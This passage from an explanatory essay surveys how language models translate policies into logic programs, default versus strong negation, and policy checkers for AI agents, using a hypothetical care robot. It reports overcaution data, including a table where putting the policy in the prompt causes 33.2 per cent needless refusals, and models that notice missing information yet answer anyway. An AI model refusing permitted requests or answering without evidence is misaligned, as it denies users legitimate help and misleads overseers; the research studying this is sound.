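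| Model | Answers directly | States every value first | Translates for a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59 | 82 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 45 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama3-8B | 48 | 48 | 70 |

Delegating to a solver worked better for every model. Llama3-8B gained nothing from stating the values first, partly because it then produced more unreadable answers. With those answers excluded, the model improved from 49 to 62 per cent.

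Translation was unusually easy in this test, though. Each English sentence corresponds closely to one rule, and the prompt included instructions for encoding "unless", which a hospital policy does not provide.

Training on solver-checked examples also helped. One small model went from 41 to 91 per cent, but it did no better than before training when the same programs were worded more abstractly.

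### Models as authors of answer-set programs

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had language models write entire answer-set programs. The model turns a problem stated in English into a program, and clingo runs it. The model then looks at the output and either accepts it or revises the program. Ishay and Lee tested five models on logic puzzles, unusual Sudokus, a planning task and two benchmarks of reasoning with defaults and exceptions.

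On average, the models solved 51.3 per cent of the problems without a solver. They solved 54.6 per cent when they wrote a program but could not revise it, and 78.0 per cent when they could. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 93.9 per cent and needed less than one revision per problem. A short guide to the language helped the models more than a guide eight times as long.

The revisions mostly fixed errors that clingo can detect. On the puzzles and Sudokus, 360 of the four reasoning models' first drafts did not compile, but only 18 programs still failed to compile after revision. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer set rose slightly, from 117 to 127, presumably because syntax errors had been hiding other mistakes. A care-robot program that uses `not` where it needs `-` has this second kind of error, since clingo runs it without reporting a problem.

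The model itself has to catch such mistakes, and it sometimes accepts a wrong result. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5 per cent were wrong, compared with 37 per cent for DeepSeek V3, the weakest model. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. A hospital should still have someone other than the program's author check it, preferably with test records that include a blank one.

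Ishay and Lee also replaced clingo with an SMT solver, which works in classical logic and has no default negation. When neither system was given a language guide, the SMT solver did better on most of the puzzles. But on skeptical questions about defaults, its accuracy was 35.8 per cent, against 92.9 per cent with answer-set programming. The SMT version answered "unknown" to 94.5 per cent of these questions, although that was the right answer for only about a third. Without default negation, a rule such as "birds fly unless they are penguins" cannot be used to conclude that a bird flies until there is proof that it is not a penguin. A ward robot built this way would rarely overstep, but it would ask staff more questions than they could handle.

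### From "must" to "may"

A model that translates a policy also has to relate obligation, permission and prohibition to one another. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with short inferences in English. GPT-4o, the best of the five models tested, accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" in only 57 per cent of cases, but always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

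Part of the problem was the wording of some items, which expressed permission as "you can choose to". GPT-4o's output included the objection that someone who must take care of their health has no choice about it. That is a fair reading of the English, so the 57 per cent figure probably understates how well the model handles the logic. The same reading shows how a translator could write two unrelated predicates for a duty and a permission. The care robot would then depend on the extra rule that derives a permission from a duty.

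GPT-4o was less accurate at inferring "obligatory not to" from "not permitted" when the prompt told it to reason step by step (32 per cent correct) than when it answered immediately (72 per cent).

The models also made errors with negation in two-premise arguments. For example, "If Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student" do not imply that she is not required to submit assignments, because another rule might require it. Models that accept this inference are in effect applying the closed-world assumption to the list of rules. Ozeki and colleagues found this invalid pattern particularly hard for GPT-4o. All five models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the patterns would make good test cases for newer translators.

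### A policy checker with an "unknown" value

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for AI agents whose design is close to the care robot's. Before an agent acts, a language model converts the proposed action into a record with fixed fields, such as the recipient, the kind of data and the authorization. The model is instructed to extract only what the evidence supports and to mark any other field `unknown`. Rules then allow or refuse the action, and if no rule applies, the policy abstains.

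A second language model proposes new rules from feedback on earlier decisions. Software rejects any set of rules in which two could give opposite verdicts on the same action, so abstentions always come from gaps, not from conflicting rules. A new rule takes effect only after enough cases support it. With the published settings, this takes 13 cases if none contradicts the rule and about 32 if one does.

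However, `unknown` is an ordinary value in this system, like "external" or "confidential", and a condition can require a field's value to be in a list or not in it. For the care robot, suppose a rule allows disclosure if the patient's decision is not in the list {refused}. An `unknown` decision is not in that list, so the rule allows disclosure. This is default negation again, even though the system had correctly recorded that the decision was unknown. Nguyen and colleagues point out that adding `unknown` to the list fixes this, but the rule's author has to remember to do it every time.

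The checker had to distinguish safe from unsafe actions on three benchmarks. By the end, its rules covered 80 to 89 per cent of new actions. On the covered actions, it scored 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another, where 1 is perfect. These scores were 0.02 and 0.09 higher than those of the best alternative.

These scores exclude cases where the policy abstained. In a test of the complete system, another language model decided those cases, and in a test of the system's components, every abstention counted as an error. Nobody measured whether the policy abstained in the right cases or whether the first model marked the right fields `unknown`. Nguyen and colleagues leave escalation to future work.

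### Probabilities instead of "unknown"

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, use probabilities where VEPA has an "unknown" value. Their system checks a chatbot's replies. For each predicate, such as "the user's request is harmful", a language model has to answer True or False. The software takes the probabilities the model assigns to these two words and rescales them to add up to one:

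P(predicate) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

ProbLog, a logic programming language with probabilities, then computes how likely it is that the reply breaks a rule.

The rescaling removes any sign that the model had no basis for an answer. Suppose we ask whether the patient has consented, and the model assigns 2 per cent to "True", 1 per cent to "False" and the rest to words such as "unclear". The formula gives "True" a probability of 0.02/0.03, or 67 per cent. This exceeds the system's usual threshold of 50 per cent, so a rule permitting disclosure with consent would apply. A better design would offer the model a third option and keep that option's probability separate.

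Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on 450 prompts, of which 200 were unsafe. A second language model judged the replies.

| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Needless refusals on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

The system works well if avoiding harm matters much more than being helpful. In one failure, similar to the care robot's case, a user asked how to get another person's official record. The language model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was. ProbLog multiplied these and got 0.006, so the system kept the reply.

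The policy had no predicate for whether the user was authorized to see the record. As with the coerced patient, the missing concept produced a confident verdict and no question. (The reply only directed the user to the relevant government office, which, as Chatterji and colleagues point out, was arguably safe.)

### Do models notice that something is missing?

All of these designs depend on the language model abstaining when evidence is missing. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model can't do well by always abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) says that AbstentionBench's 20 datasets include clinical intake dialogues and moral dilemmas, and that many of the unanswerable questions leave out a premise needed to answer them. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench's results show that training models to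 reason makes them worse at abstaining.

More recent results are not much better. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions that lacked necessary information, although they did very well on complete questions. Some models detected that information was missing but answered anyway, much as o4-mini did with undefined propositions. The figures date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

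Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes on NAF-Bench. The prompt in that benchmark contains the whole program, so the model can work out from the rules that an answer "cannot be determined." Working from a patient's file requires a different skill, because the model first has to notice that a fact is absent.

A common remedy is to make a model abstain when its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) calls this "an implicitly closed-world rule", because it treats low support as rejection. Judging whether a question has an answer at all requires a different signal from judging whether a given answer is likely to be correct. For the care robot, it is therefore probably better to ask the model directly whether the file records a decision by the patient, and only then what the decision was.

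### A test with both negations

None of these tests combines strong and default negation in moral cases. NAF-Bench leaves out strong negation. The inferences about obligation and permission involve no programs, and the problems that models wrote programs for were not about moral policies. The two policy checkers deal with realistic harms, but neither uses strong negation in its rules.

A suitable test would start with policies that use "not allowed", "not required" and "unless", each paired with an expert-checked reference program. Researchers would separately score how well the model extracts facts from a patient's file when given the correct rules, and how well it translates the policy when given the correct facts. A solver could then compare the model's program with the reference on every possible record and count how often "unknown" became yes or no, and how often a definite answer became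 "unknown".

Blank records should make up a large share of the test. The mistaken rule `-permitted(disclose) :- not consents.` gives different verdicts from the care robot's original rules only when the record is blank. The verdicts are the same if the patient consented, if she refused, and even if she signed one of two forms and nobody knows which.
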